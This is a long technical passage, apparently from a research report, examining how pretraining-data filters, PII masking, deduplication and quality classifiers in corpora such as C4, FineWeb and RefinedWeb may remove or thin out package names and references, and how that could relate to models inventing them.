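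- Delete lines with fewer than three words and pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Delete any line that contains the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a notice asking readers to enable it.
- Delete any page that contains an opening curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose.

Another version of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* gives the limits as five words and three sentences. It also adds a rule that deletes Wikipedia's citation markers, such as "citation needed" or a number in square brackets.

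These rules remove both commands from the OpenCV guide, and probably its whole version table, because none of those lines ends in punctuation. The paragraphs about the library stay, so the model is trained on a description of OpenCV that leaves out what to install.

The order of the rules also matters. A Dutch adaptation of the C4 program, published on Hugging Face's website, drops lines without final punctuation before it checks for curly brackets, which cause it to delete the whole page. Most lines of code end in a bracket, comma or semicolon, so the program removes them before this check. If Google's own program used the same order, many programming tutorials entered C4 as prose with the code missing, although the C4 paper describes deleting such pages entirely.

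The Dutch program removes bracketed numbers from every page, not just those from Wikipedia. In an online article with numbered references, this deletes the numbers that link claims to their sources. The reference list may survive, but the text no longer shows which claim each entry supports.

Ravichander and colleagues searched C4 for package names that Llama models had invented. C4 leaves out lines that don't end in punctuation, so it should contain few bare `import` statements. Many of the matches therefore probably come from ordinary sentences, which makes them weaker evidence that the models copied a misleading line of code.

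Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules when they built FineWeb. The punctuation rule gave the largest improvement on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. But it removed about 30% of the tokens, so they left it out and kept the other rules, which together removed about 7%. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% of the tokens and raised the score only slightly.

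Without the punctuation rule running first, the bracket rule applies to every line. A single snippet of Java, Rust or JavaScript should be enough to remove a tutorial from FineWeb. A box with a BibTeX reference should have the same effect, because every BibTeX entry has an opening curly bracket. Python guides are removed less often because Python uses fewer curly brackets. The rules are therefore more likely to remove JavaScript package names than Python ones, but the rates of invented package names do not clearly follow this pattern. JavaScript's rate was higher than Python's in 2024 but lower in 2026.

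### Rules for whole pages

Most of the rules for Gopher, a DeepMind model, judge the page as a whole. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) explains that the team chose simple rules over a trained classifier partly to avoid discarding dialects. A page has to meet all of these conditions:

- It has between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 characters.
- At least 80% of the words contain a letter.
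- It contains at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".
- No more than 90% of the lines start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% end with an ellipsis.
- There is at most one hash symbol, and at most one ellipsis, for every ten words.

Other limits remove repetitive pages. For example, a page is removed if repeated lines make up more than 30% of its lines, or if its most frequent two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of its characters. The team applied these rules only to its own web collection, which supplied 48% of Gopher's training data, and not to its code, books or news.

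The rules are still in use. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) places Gopher's quality rules near the start of its pipeline and the repetition rules after them. NVIDIA's *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter* documents filters based on Gopher and C4.

FineWeb's makers applied Gopher's rules at their original limits and then added three of their own. They collected more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse set of web pages, looked for values that separated the two, and tested 16 candidate rules by training models. The three they kept delete a page in any of these cases:

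- At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.14% of tokens removed).
- Repeated lines contain at least 10% of its characters (12.47%).
- At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73%).

Another corpus combines the two approaches. The rules in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) delete lines that consist of a single word, only digits or mainly capital letters, and shorten others that match phrases such as "Read more...". They delete the whole page if the flagged lines hold more than 5% of its words. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that these rules are hard to apply exactly, because the RefinedWeb paper does not define "mainly" or list all the phrases.

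### A dependency list and a bibliography under the rules

Python projects often list their dependencies in a plain text file, one package per line:

```
numpy==1.26.4
pandas==2.2.2
scipy==1.13.1
requests==2.32.3
pillow==10.4.0
opencv-python==4.10.0.84
scikit-learn==1.5.1
matplotlib==3.9.2
PyYAML==6.0.2
djangorestframework==3.15.2
```

The bibliography used here is the first ten entries in the FineWeb paper's reference list, which contain about 360 words. The table assumes that each list is alone on its page, that each entry is on one line, and that any text between two spaces counts as a word.

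| Rule | Dependency list | Bibliography |
|---|---|---|
| **C4:** line ends in punctuation | Fail, all ten lines | Pass |
| **C4:** enough words on the line | Fail, one word each | Pass |
| **C4:** no curly bracket | Pass | Pass |
| **C4:** no "Javascript" | Pass | Pass |
| **C4:** citation markers | Nothing to remove | Entries stay, numbers go |
| **Gopher:** at least 50 words | Fail, 10 | Pass |
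| **Gopher:** average word length of 3 to 10 | Fail, 16.9 | Pass, about 6 |
| **Gopher:** 80% of words contain a letter | Pass, 100% | Pass, 94% |
| **Gopher:** two of the eight common words | Fail, none | Pass, exactly two |
| **Gopher:** few bullet points | Pass | Pass |
| **Gopher:** little repetition | Pass | Pass |
| **FineWeb:** over 12% of lines end in punctuation | Fail, 0% | Pass, 100% |
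| **FineWeb:** under 67% of lines are short | Fail, 100% | Pass, 0% |
| **FineWeb:** under 10% of characters in repeated lines | Pass | Pass |

The dependency list fails all three sets of rules. The bibliography passes them, but it barely meets Gopher's common-word rule because the only words it contains from Gopher's list are "and", which appears several times, and the "of" in the title "Mixtral of experts".

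Some rules keep the dependency list if enough other text surrounds it. Suppose the list appears in a tutorial where each paragraph is one long line ending in a full stop. With four paragraphs, 10 of the 14 lines are short (71%), and FineWeb's rules delete the page. With five, the share falls to 66.7%, just under the limit, and they keep the page with all ten package names. C4's rules delete the ten names however much prose surrounds them. RefinedWeb's rules also delete the names, and they delete the whole page if it has fewer than 200 words in total.

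If `pip install` comes before each of the ten package names and the page contains nothing else, that phrase makes up 37% of the page's characters. Gopher's limit is 20%, so cheat sheets of installation commands are at particular risk of being removed.

C4's punctuation rule can also damage bibliographies in other formats. Some citation styles put the DOI last with no full stop after it, so the rule deletes only the entries that have a DOI. Text from a PDF may spread each entry over several lines, in which case C4 keeps only the last line and loses most of the authors.

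Links added by a journal's website can cause a filter to remove the whole article. Suppose an article has 60 paragraphs and 50 references, and the extractor puts the words "Google Scholar" on a separate line after each reference. Then 49 of the 160 lines (30.6%) repeat an earlier one. This is slightly over Gopher's limit, so the filter removes the article along with its references.

These calculations suggest that hand-written rules are much more likely to remove package lists than references. The calculations cannot show how many package names a corpus loses, because names on a removed list may also appear on other pages.

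Large models may also do better with less filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. Gopher's repetition rules alone left 45.3% of the tokens, and its common-word rule left 50.4%. Much of what the common-word rule removed must have been text in other languages, because an English-language filter left only 28.2%. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the full sample, given enough passes through the data.

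Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the larger models after enough training. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from such a document which words occur together. A dependency list likewise has almost no grammar but shows which names exist and which ones projects use together.

The study doesn't test exact identifiers. It mainly measures how well models predict text from C4, FineWeb's educational subset and a collection of synthetic texts, none of which contains many package lists. The benefit also requires a great deal of computation. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could become the best choice at about 10^30 arithmetic operations.

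### Scientific papers without their bibliographies

Scientific papers often enter a corpus as LaTeX source, the markup many researchers write in, and separately from web pages. Meta's developers reportedly deleted the bibliography from every arXiv paper in the training data of the first Llama model. The makers of RedPajama, an open imitation of that data, reportedly did the same.

The citations in the body of the paper remain. A sentence might end with `\cite{kandpal2022large}`, where the key in brackets is a label chosen by the writer, often combining the cited paper's first author's surname, the year and a word from the title. From this key, a model could learn that someone named Kandpal published something relevant in 2022, but the full title, the co-authors and the place of publication were in the deleted entry.

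Topaz and colleagues found citations with correct first authors and invented co-authors. The deletion could contribute to this pattern, but ordinary prose may have the same effect, and full references may still reach the model through web pages and published PDFs. Nobody appears to have tested whether the deletion contributes.

Meta's developers did the opposite with Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific work. They kept the citations, writing each one as the title of the cited work between special markers. The model could then learn to predict a reference from the text before it, and larger versions did this more accurately. But users found that Galactica still attributed non-existent papers to real researchers, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration within days.

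Comparing Galactica with Llama cannot show what the bibliographies contributed. Galactica's training text was mostly scientific and Llama's was mostly general web text, and the models also differed in size and in how often their training repeated the same documents. A controlled test would train two copies of one model on the same papers, one with the bibliographies and one without, and prompt both for references. A third copy, trained with the references as ordinary text, would separate the effect of the markers.

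### Masking personal data

The case for masking is strong. Models can memorise text word for word, and researchers have extracted real people's contact details from them. A model learns almost nothing useful about language from a stranger's email address, so replacing it removes little of value and may prevent harm.

FineWeb's masking program replaces each email address with either `email@example.com` or `firstname.lastname@example.org`. Hugging Face (2024) explained this to a user who had asked how the process worked, apparently after mistaking one of these substitutes for a real address that the program had missed. Both substitutes use domains reserved for examples, so a model that repeats them doesn't reveal anyone's real address. Dolma instead replaces addresses with labels for the type of data removed, which are harder to mistake for real addresses.

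Developers of coding models mask more types of data. *Granite Code Models* (2024), on a family of IBM models, describes using a trained detector to find names, user names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses in source code. IBM replaced most of these with labels, but it replaced IP addresses with synthetic ones.

Masking can damage identifiers that resemble personal data. If a detector mistook the version number in `opencv-python==4.10.0.84` for an IP address and replaced it with a synthetic one, the result would almost certainly be a version that does not exist. The JavaScript command `npm install lodash@4.17.21` installs a particular version of the lodash package. Because `lodash@4.17.21` has a name, an @ sign and parts separated by dots, a loosely written email pattern could match it and turn the command into `npm install email@example.com`. Masking user names could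 also damage identifiers that contain them, such as the addresses of GitHub projects.

The overall effect on package names is probably small. Most version numbers have three parts, so they can't be confused with IP addresses, and many installation commands give no version at all. A careful pattern for email addresses would also not match a string whose domain consists only of digits.

No study appears to have counted how often models reproduce masking placeholders. It would be difficult to tell which ones came from masking, because people also write `email@example.com` in documentation. A researcher could train a model on masked and unmasked versions of the same text and compare how often each version leads it to produce the placeholders.

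### File types and licence notices in code

Source code collections are the main protection for package names that web rules remove, but they have rules of their own. *RedPajama* (2024) lists the file types that its makers kept from GitHub projects. The list includes Python, JavaScript, Rust and Java programs but omits many of the files in which those projects declare their dependencies:

| Language | Dependency files left out | Dependency files kept |
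|---|---|---|
| Python | `requirements.txt`, `pyproject.toml` | `setup.py` |
| JavaScript | `package.json`, `package-lock.json` | None of these |
| Rust | `Cargo.toml`, `Cargo.lock` | None of these |
| Java | `build.gradle` | `pom.xml` |

The list also omits `.bib` files, in which researchers store references, though it includes LaTeX files.

A lock file such as `package-lock.json` records the exact version of every package a project uses, including those its dependencies need. There are good reasons to leave lock files out of training data, since programs generate them and they can run to thousands of lines of names, numbers and checksums. But they are an unusually reliable source of package names, because the names come from packages the installer found.

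For Python, this selection favours import names such as `rest_framework` over package names such as `djangorestframework`. The imbalance may be much weaker than this suggests, because RedPajama also kept README files, shell scripts and Dockerfiles (instructions for setting up a program's environment), which often contain installation commands. Nobody appears to have counted how many package names appear only in the excluded files.

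The selection also differs between corpora. *OpenCoder* (2024), a paper on a newer coding model, kept 607 file types. It removed copyright notices, which appeared at the start of more than 15% of code files, because they are repetitive and irrelevant to programming. Removing them is unlikely to affect package names much, since a notice usually gives only an owner, a year and a licence. It could do so if the program deletes the whole opening comment, which sometimes also explains how to install the software.

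### Pages rewritten by a language model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, for example as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) extends this practice to languages other than English and to text of varying quality. Rewriting can recover useful content from badly written pages and supply more training text when good pages are scarce.

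A hand-written rule can delete a package name, but a rewriting model can replace it with a wrong one. The model has to copy every character, and it may leave out details that seem minor, such as a version number. It may also "correct" an unfamiliar name to a more familiar one, or add an installation command that was not on the original page. The new corpus would then include an invented name in fluent, well-organised prose, which later quality filters would probably favour. MinerU-HTML avoids this risk because it only labels blocks of text.

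Rewriting could also make identifiers easier to learn. A model could turn a table row into a sentence such as "Install the package `opencv-python`, then import it as `cv2`." That sentence would pass C4's punctuation rule and make clear how the two names are related, which the original row may not have done. Several rewrites of one page would also repeat the name in different contexts. Models learn frequent facts more reliably, so this repetition might help them learn the names of rare packages, if every copy is correct.

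No published study appears to have measured how often rewriting preserves exact strings. A basic check would compare the package names, DOIs and version numbers in each original page with those in its rewrite, and count those lost and those added. The added ones deserve more attention, because each is either a correct detail the rewriting model learned in its own training or a false identifier that would enter the new training data.

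## Deduplication

Deduplication compares pages and removes text that appears elsewhere, whereas hand-written rules filter each page by its own text. Deduplication normally leaves at least one copy, so it seldom deletes a package name or reference from the corpus entirely. But it changes how often each one appears in the training data, and a model learns an arbitrary string mainly through repetition.

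Two common deduplication methods are exact-substring matching, which finds long passages repeated word for word in otherwise different documents, and MinHash, which finds whole documents that are nearly the same.

### Exact-substring matching

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built a program that removes repeated passages in four steps:

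1. It joins all the documents into one long sequence.
2. It lists every suffix, meaning every stretch of text that starts somewhere in the sequence and runs to the end. The suffixes of "banana" are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a".
3. It sorts the suffixes alphabetically. The sorted list of their starting positions is a suffix array.
4. It compares neighbours in the list. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up side by side, so a single scan finds every repeat. If two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, the program deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

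Repeated passages of this length made up 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% in a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4.

A single install command such as `pip install opencv-python==4.10.0.84` is well below the 50-token limit, so the program removes it only as part of a longer passage, such as installation instructions that several tutorials copied from the same page. References are more likely to be removed on their own. The ten entries from the FineWeb paper's bibliography average about 36 words, which is probably 50 tokens or more with the initials and punctuation. If two papers print the same long reference in the same citation style, the program could cut it from one of them, and references to famous papers would lose the most copies.

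Deduplication programs differ in whether they always keep one copy of a repeated passage. Lee and colleagues describe deleting a passage from one of two matching documents. But *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes the same version of C4 as the result of deleting any 50-token string that occurred more than once, which could mean that no copy survived.

A similar problem can arise when developers split a corpus into separate parts, or shards, because one suffix array for the whole corpus would take too much computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, analyse a rule that keeps a passage only if it occurs once in its shard. If C copies fall at random into N shards, the expected number of survivors is:

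C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With 33 shards, about nine out of 12 copies survive, but on average fewer than one out of 200 does. This rule could therefore remove a reference that hundreds of papers print identically and keep a less familiar one.

### MinHash

Comparing every pair of documents in a web corpus would take far too long. MinHash avoids this by reducing each document to a short list of numbers. Penedo and colleagues used it for FineWeb as follows:

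1. The program splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. A hash function turns each sequence into a number, and the program records the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either.
3. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight.
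4. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
5. The program joins duplicates into clusters and keeps one document from each, chosen at random. Two documents can end up in the same cluster because both match a third.

For two documents with similarity s, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s^8)^14. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, which separates similar from dissimilar documents more sharply but needs much more computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* also reports using 9,000 hash functions.

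| Similarity | Chance of a match in FineWeb | Chance of a match with 9,000 hash functions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 30% |
| 75% | 77% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 85% | 98.8% | Almost 100% |

Lee and colleagues then checked each match by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other, and required a similarity above 0.8 on that measure too.

MinHash gives a package name no more weight than any other word. Suppose two copies of the OpenCV guide each have 400 words and differ only in one version number. The change affects five of the 396 five-word sequences in each copy, so the similarity is 97.5%. MinHash will almost certainly flag the pages as duplicates, and the corpus will keep only one of the two version numbers.

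The same can happen to pages about different packages. Suppose a website generates a 200-word page for every package from one template, and the package name appears three times on each page. Two such pages have a similarity of about 86% and match 99% of the time. If all the pages join one cluster, the corpus keeps only one of the site's package names. Lee and colleagues found many near-duplicates in C4 that differed only in the names of places, businesses or products, and the largest cluster contained 250,933 documents. Documentation pages usually have enough unique text to avoid this, but short registry entries and pages that list only an article's title, authors and DOI may not.

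### The case for removing copies

Early studies of deduplication found large benefits. Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on a version deduplicated with MinHash, and one on a version deduplicated with exact-substring matching. After one pass through its training data, each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. For the model trained on the original C4, 1.93% of generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with 0.19% for the MinHash model and 0.14% for the exact-substring model. Deduplication also made the datasets up to 19% smaller, which reduces training time, and models trained on the deduplicated data generally predicted unseen text at least as well.

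In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied attacks that recover private information by generating large amounts of text and picking out what the model has memorised. On average, models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The model that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4 without exact repeats reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the one trained on the original dataset.

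In these results, all copying counts as a fault. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they treated phone numbers, common phrases and famous quotations alike, and that they did not investigate the drawbacks of deduplication. They suggest that it might make models worse at answering questions without looking anything up, which requires memorisation, and that it might remove only the attribution from a text, so that a model learns the content but not its source.

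### Fewer copies of an arbitrary string

The same relation between repetition and copying may apply to package names. If ten times as many copies make a string 1,000 times as common in the output, the output rate grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies. Cutting a package name from two copies to one would then make it about one-eighth as common in the output. The true effect on package names is unknown, because Kandpal and colleagues mostly measured 100-character sequences in unprompted text from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, according to research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025).

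Deduplication changes the monofact rate, the share of observations that are facts seen exactly once. For example, suppose a corpus mentions 3,000 package names. Of these, 1,000 appear once, 1,500 appear twice because another site copied the page, and 500 appear 12 times on pages that different people wrote.

| Names | Mentions before deduplication | Mentions after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on one page | 1,000 | 1,000 |
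| 1,500 on a page and its copy | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 500 on 12 distinct pages | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **8,500** |
| **Monofact rate** | **1,000 / 10,000 = 10%** | **2,500 / 8,500 = 29%** |

No name has disappeared, but the monofact rate has nearly tripled. Deduplicated text does not meet the Kalai–Vempala bound's assumption of independent samples, so this increase does not mean that the model must invent 19 percentage points more names. The example is a heuristic for spotting names at risk, not a prediction.

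The original 10% is not a sound estimate either, because a page and its copy are not independent observations. Counting both is like the botanist recording the same plant twice and concluding that the species is less rare than it is. The 29% may be the better estimate of how often future pages will mention a name missing from the corpus. The practical concern is the 1,500 names that now appear in the training data once instead of twice.

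Deduplication could also improve accuracy. Removing copies leaves room in the training budget for other pages, some of which contain names the model would not otherwise have seen. It also reduces the repetition of false names. If several sites mirror a tutorial that wrongly gives `cv2` as the package to install, deduplication leaves only one copy of the error.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports harm when repeated text made up a tenth of the training tokens, a proportion chosen to imitate the results of imperfect deduplication. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that more capable models increasingly learn the same thing from documents that differ in wording but not in meaning. A large model might therefore learn less from several paraphrased tutorials than their number suggests, though the repetition could still help it learn an exact name that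 appears in them.

### Miao and Kearns's experiments

The best evidence that repetition can reduce invention comes from Miao and Kearns, who published the final version of their study in February 2026. They varied the monofact rate in small datasets, then repeated some of the examples while holding that rate fixed.

Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. The training data were facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invention rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miao and Kearns then counted some of the training statements an extra time. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the rate of invention in some cases. Counting every statement an extra time had no effect, because these models' probabilities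 depend only on relative counts.

For the second part, they fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, both older language models, on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. In the main test, the monofact rate was 27.65%, and Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of fine-tuning. Invention by T5-small fell by about 40%. The timing mattered, and the two families responded in opposite ways:

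| Model | Early repetition | Late repetition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | Little or no change | Less invention | Little or no change |
| T5-large | Little or no change | Less invention | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium | Less invention | More invention | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 large | Less invention | More invention | Little or no change |

The reduction in the GPT-2 models was only 8% to 10%. These models are closer in design to most current chatbots than T5 is, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant.

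Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that when it generates text freely, it returns to them more often and is less likely to produce a false statement. This explanation limits how far the result applies to package names, because a model can make fewer errors by writing about a few familiar people, but someone who asks how to install a particular library needs that library's name. Miao and Kearns tested this kind of recall separately by giving the models a person's name and asking for a detail. After the late repetition, T5-small's errors on that test dipped slightly and then levelled off, whereas without the repetition they continued to fall.

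They also chose the repeated examples at random. They suspect that repeating the monofacts would work better, but did not test it. They did not deduplicate a pretraining corpus either. The study therefore shows that the frequency of facts in fine-tuning data can change the rate of invention, but not that ordinary deduplication raises it.

### Global and per-crawl deduplication

Penedo and colleagues trained a clearly better model when they deduplicated each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately than when they deduplicated all of them together. They had expected that removing more duplicates would give a better model. To deduplicate the snapshots together, they started with the newest and removed any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better than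 one trained without deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens.

To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from 2013. Global deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text, and global deduplication had removed many good pages because later snapshots also contained them.

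The team suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. Four lighter kinds of global deduplication, applied after the per-snapshot step, also made the models worse. One kept a single page for each web address, and the others removed repeated lines.

Per-crawl deduplication probably helps long-lived identifiers. A documentation page that stays online for years can remain in dozens of snapshots, while one for a new package appears in only a few. But the experiment doesn't show that models benefited from seeing the same page repeatedly. The sample of 350 billion tokens was less than 2% of the text, so even a page in all 96 snapshots would appear in it less than twice on average. The improvement may have come from a larger share of good pages.

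Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separate these two effects. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM corpus, which still contains many duplicates, and chose the text in four ways:

| Text used for training | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| A random sample after global deduplication | 41.7 | 28.5 |
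| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Whole groups of duplicates, kept or dropped together | 34.1 | 25.1 |

The random sample was so small that it contained few repeats, but documents with many copies were more likely to be in it. The third sample had no repeats and still did well, although its rule excluded over 96% of the documents. Documents with many copies therefore seem to be better on average, but training on repeated copies did serious harm. The 14-point gap on MMLU between the first two rows may exaggerate the effect, because a similar comparison with 12-billion-parameter models gave scores of 58.3 and 56.8. Repeats that lower these general scores might still help a model learn a package name.

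### Keeping some copies, or recording the count

Several newer corpora treat the number of copies as useful information. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe TxT360, a corpus that combines web pages with 14 other sources. They removed duplicates globally but recorded how many each document had, so that developers can repeat documents to recreate their natural frequency on the web. They report strong results from a simple mixture built this way. Their 65-billion-parameter model, K2 Diamond, does not test the idea, because they trained it on other data while TxT360 was still unfinished.

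For its xGen-small models, Salesforce also keeps a fixed number of near-duplicates from each cluster, so a good document can be repeated in different versions (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *xGen-small Technical Report*). It records how many times the document occurs, in how many snapshots and on how many websites, and uses the number of occurrences alongside quality classifiers to select text. For identifiers, the number of websites may be the most useful count, because it helps to distinguish a name that many sites mention from one that a single site has displayed for years.

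*FineWeb2* describes keeping one document per cluster and then repeating some documents according to cluster size and quality, which improved the models further. The Portuguese corpus in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) has similar weights, with a cap for very large clusters because they usually contain spam or boilerplate. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes keeping half of each group of similar code files, rounded up, preferring files from popular projects. The *Olmo 3* team removed exact copies across the whole corpus but looked for near copies only within each of 32 shards. If documents fell into the shards at random, two near copies had a 1 in 32 chance of being compared.

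These choices lead to different outcomes for the 1,500 names in the example that appear on a page and its copy:

| Corpus | What remains of the two pages |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | Both if they come from different snapshots, otherwise one |
| Olmo 3 | One if they are identical, usually both if they differ slightly |
| TxT360 | One, with a record that there were two |
| xGen-small | One or both, depending on the limit per cluster, with a record of the count |
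| FineWeb2 and Fine PT-PT Web | One, which training can repeat |
| UltraData-Code | One, if they are code files |

Keeping half of each group of duplicates still reduces every pair to a single copy, so it doesn't protect the names most at risk of becoming monofacts.

Wang and colleagues directly compared rules for how many copies to keep. They trained models with 30 billion parameters on 295 billion tokens of FineWeb's educational subset after different kinds of deduplication. Two of their benchmarks, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, test factual knowledge:

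| Deduplication | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 78.8 | 51.9 |
| MinHash | 27.7 | 77.9 | 51.5 |
| MinHash, then exact-substring matching | 28.7 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 24.3 | 77.4 | 52.1 |
| MinHash, then an adjustable number of copies | 28.1 | 78.9 | 52.9 |

The adjustable rule keeps more copies of short passages and passages that recur only a few times. It differs from the one-copy rule only in how many copies it keeps, so the gap of 3.8 points on Natural Questions is some evidence for the second link, that keeping fewer copies can lower factual accuracy. The one-copy model did worst on both knowledge tests even though its overall average was higher than the average without deduplication. But exact-substring matching gave the best score on Natural Questions, so deduplication does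 not always reduce factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, which makes the smaller differences on TriviaQA hard to interpret. Neither benchmark measures invented package names or references.

Before comparing passages of ordinary text, Wang and colleagues' method replaces numbers with placeholders, so two passages that differ only in a date or page number count as the same. References to two articles by the same authors could match if only the numbers differ, and so could installation instructions for two versions of a package. The method leaves numbers in code unchanged for this reason, but an install command that has lost its code formatting may count as ordinary text. The method deletes only stretches of at least 100 characters, so a single command would usually survive, but a list of ten packages is long enough to be deleted.

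A rough test on package names would not require training a new model. The Pythia models come in pairs, one trained on a corpus called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated version of it. A researcher could ask both for install commands and references and compare the invented package names and citations. But the models in each pair differ in more than deduplication. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the deduplicated corpus has about 207 billion tokens, while training used about 300 billion. The model trained on the deduplicated corpus was therefore trained on much of its text twice, which restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

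## Quality and topic classifiers

Deduplication normally leaves at least one copy of a page. A quality classifier scores each page separately and the developer discards those below a cutoff, so a package name can disappear from the web part of a corpus if every page that mentions it scores badly. Topic classifiers work similarly but remove a chosen subject. Experiments with them provide some of the clearest causal evidence for the second link, between deletion and lower accuracy.

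### How the DataComp-LM classifier works

FastText is a simple text classifier that is fast enough to run on billions of pages. For DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were a random sample of RefinedWeb, web text that had already been filtered with hand-written rules. The other half were examples of good text. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and the rest were high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

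The classifier scores a page in four steps:

1. It splits the page into single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
2. It looks up a list of numbers that it learned for each word and pair.
3. It averages these lists.
4. It converts the average into a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the page belongs with the good examples.

Li and colleagues kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

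Because the classifier takes an average, no single word has much influence on a long page. If the OpenCV guide has 400 words, it has 799 words and word pairs, and only seven of them contain any part of the install command. Whether the guide is kept depends mostly on the paragraphs around the command. The classifier also can't check whether a package name is correct. A tutorial that wrongly tells readers to run `pip install cv2` would score almost the same as one with the right name.

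Li and colleagues chose the good examples by training 7-billion-parameter models on the pages that each set selected:

| Examples of good text | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, web pages linked from Reddit, and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Loosening the cutoff to keep 20% of the pages instead of 10% lowered the average benchmark score from 41.0 to 38.7. Human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training text. "Quality" in this pipeline therefore means resemblance to text that raised benchmark scores.

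The rules and deduplication left 13.7% of the original documents, and the classifier cut this to 1.4%. Mohri and colleagues report that the whole pipeline kept 2.1% of the raw pool's tokens, measured on a small sample.

A cut this large is a serious risk for rare names. The table gives the chance that a name loses every page that mentions it, assuming each page survives independently. The 10% column uses the classifier's overall survival rate, and the 2% column uses a guessed rate for pages it scores badly.

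| Pages that mention the name | All lost at 10% survival | All lost at 2% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |

Pages about the same library often resemble one another, so a classifier tends to keep or remove them together. This makes losing all of them more likely than the table suggests.

Developers can restore the lost names by adding other sources, but benchmark scores may discourage them from doing so. Li and colleagues mixed Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and GitHub code into several web corpora. This raised the average score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the average score of a model trained on their own filtered text from 31.1 to 29.5. They still added code and mathematics for their largest training run, and acknowledge that their models remain weaker in both areas.

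### Why changelogs and package listings might score low

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a classifier rewards. If it is as accurate as possible, a page x receives the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good is how common that kind of page is among the good examples and p_web is how common it is in the web sample. A page scores well if it is typical of the good examples and also unusual for the web.

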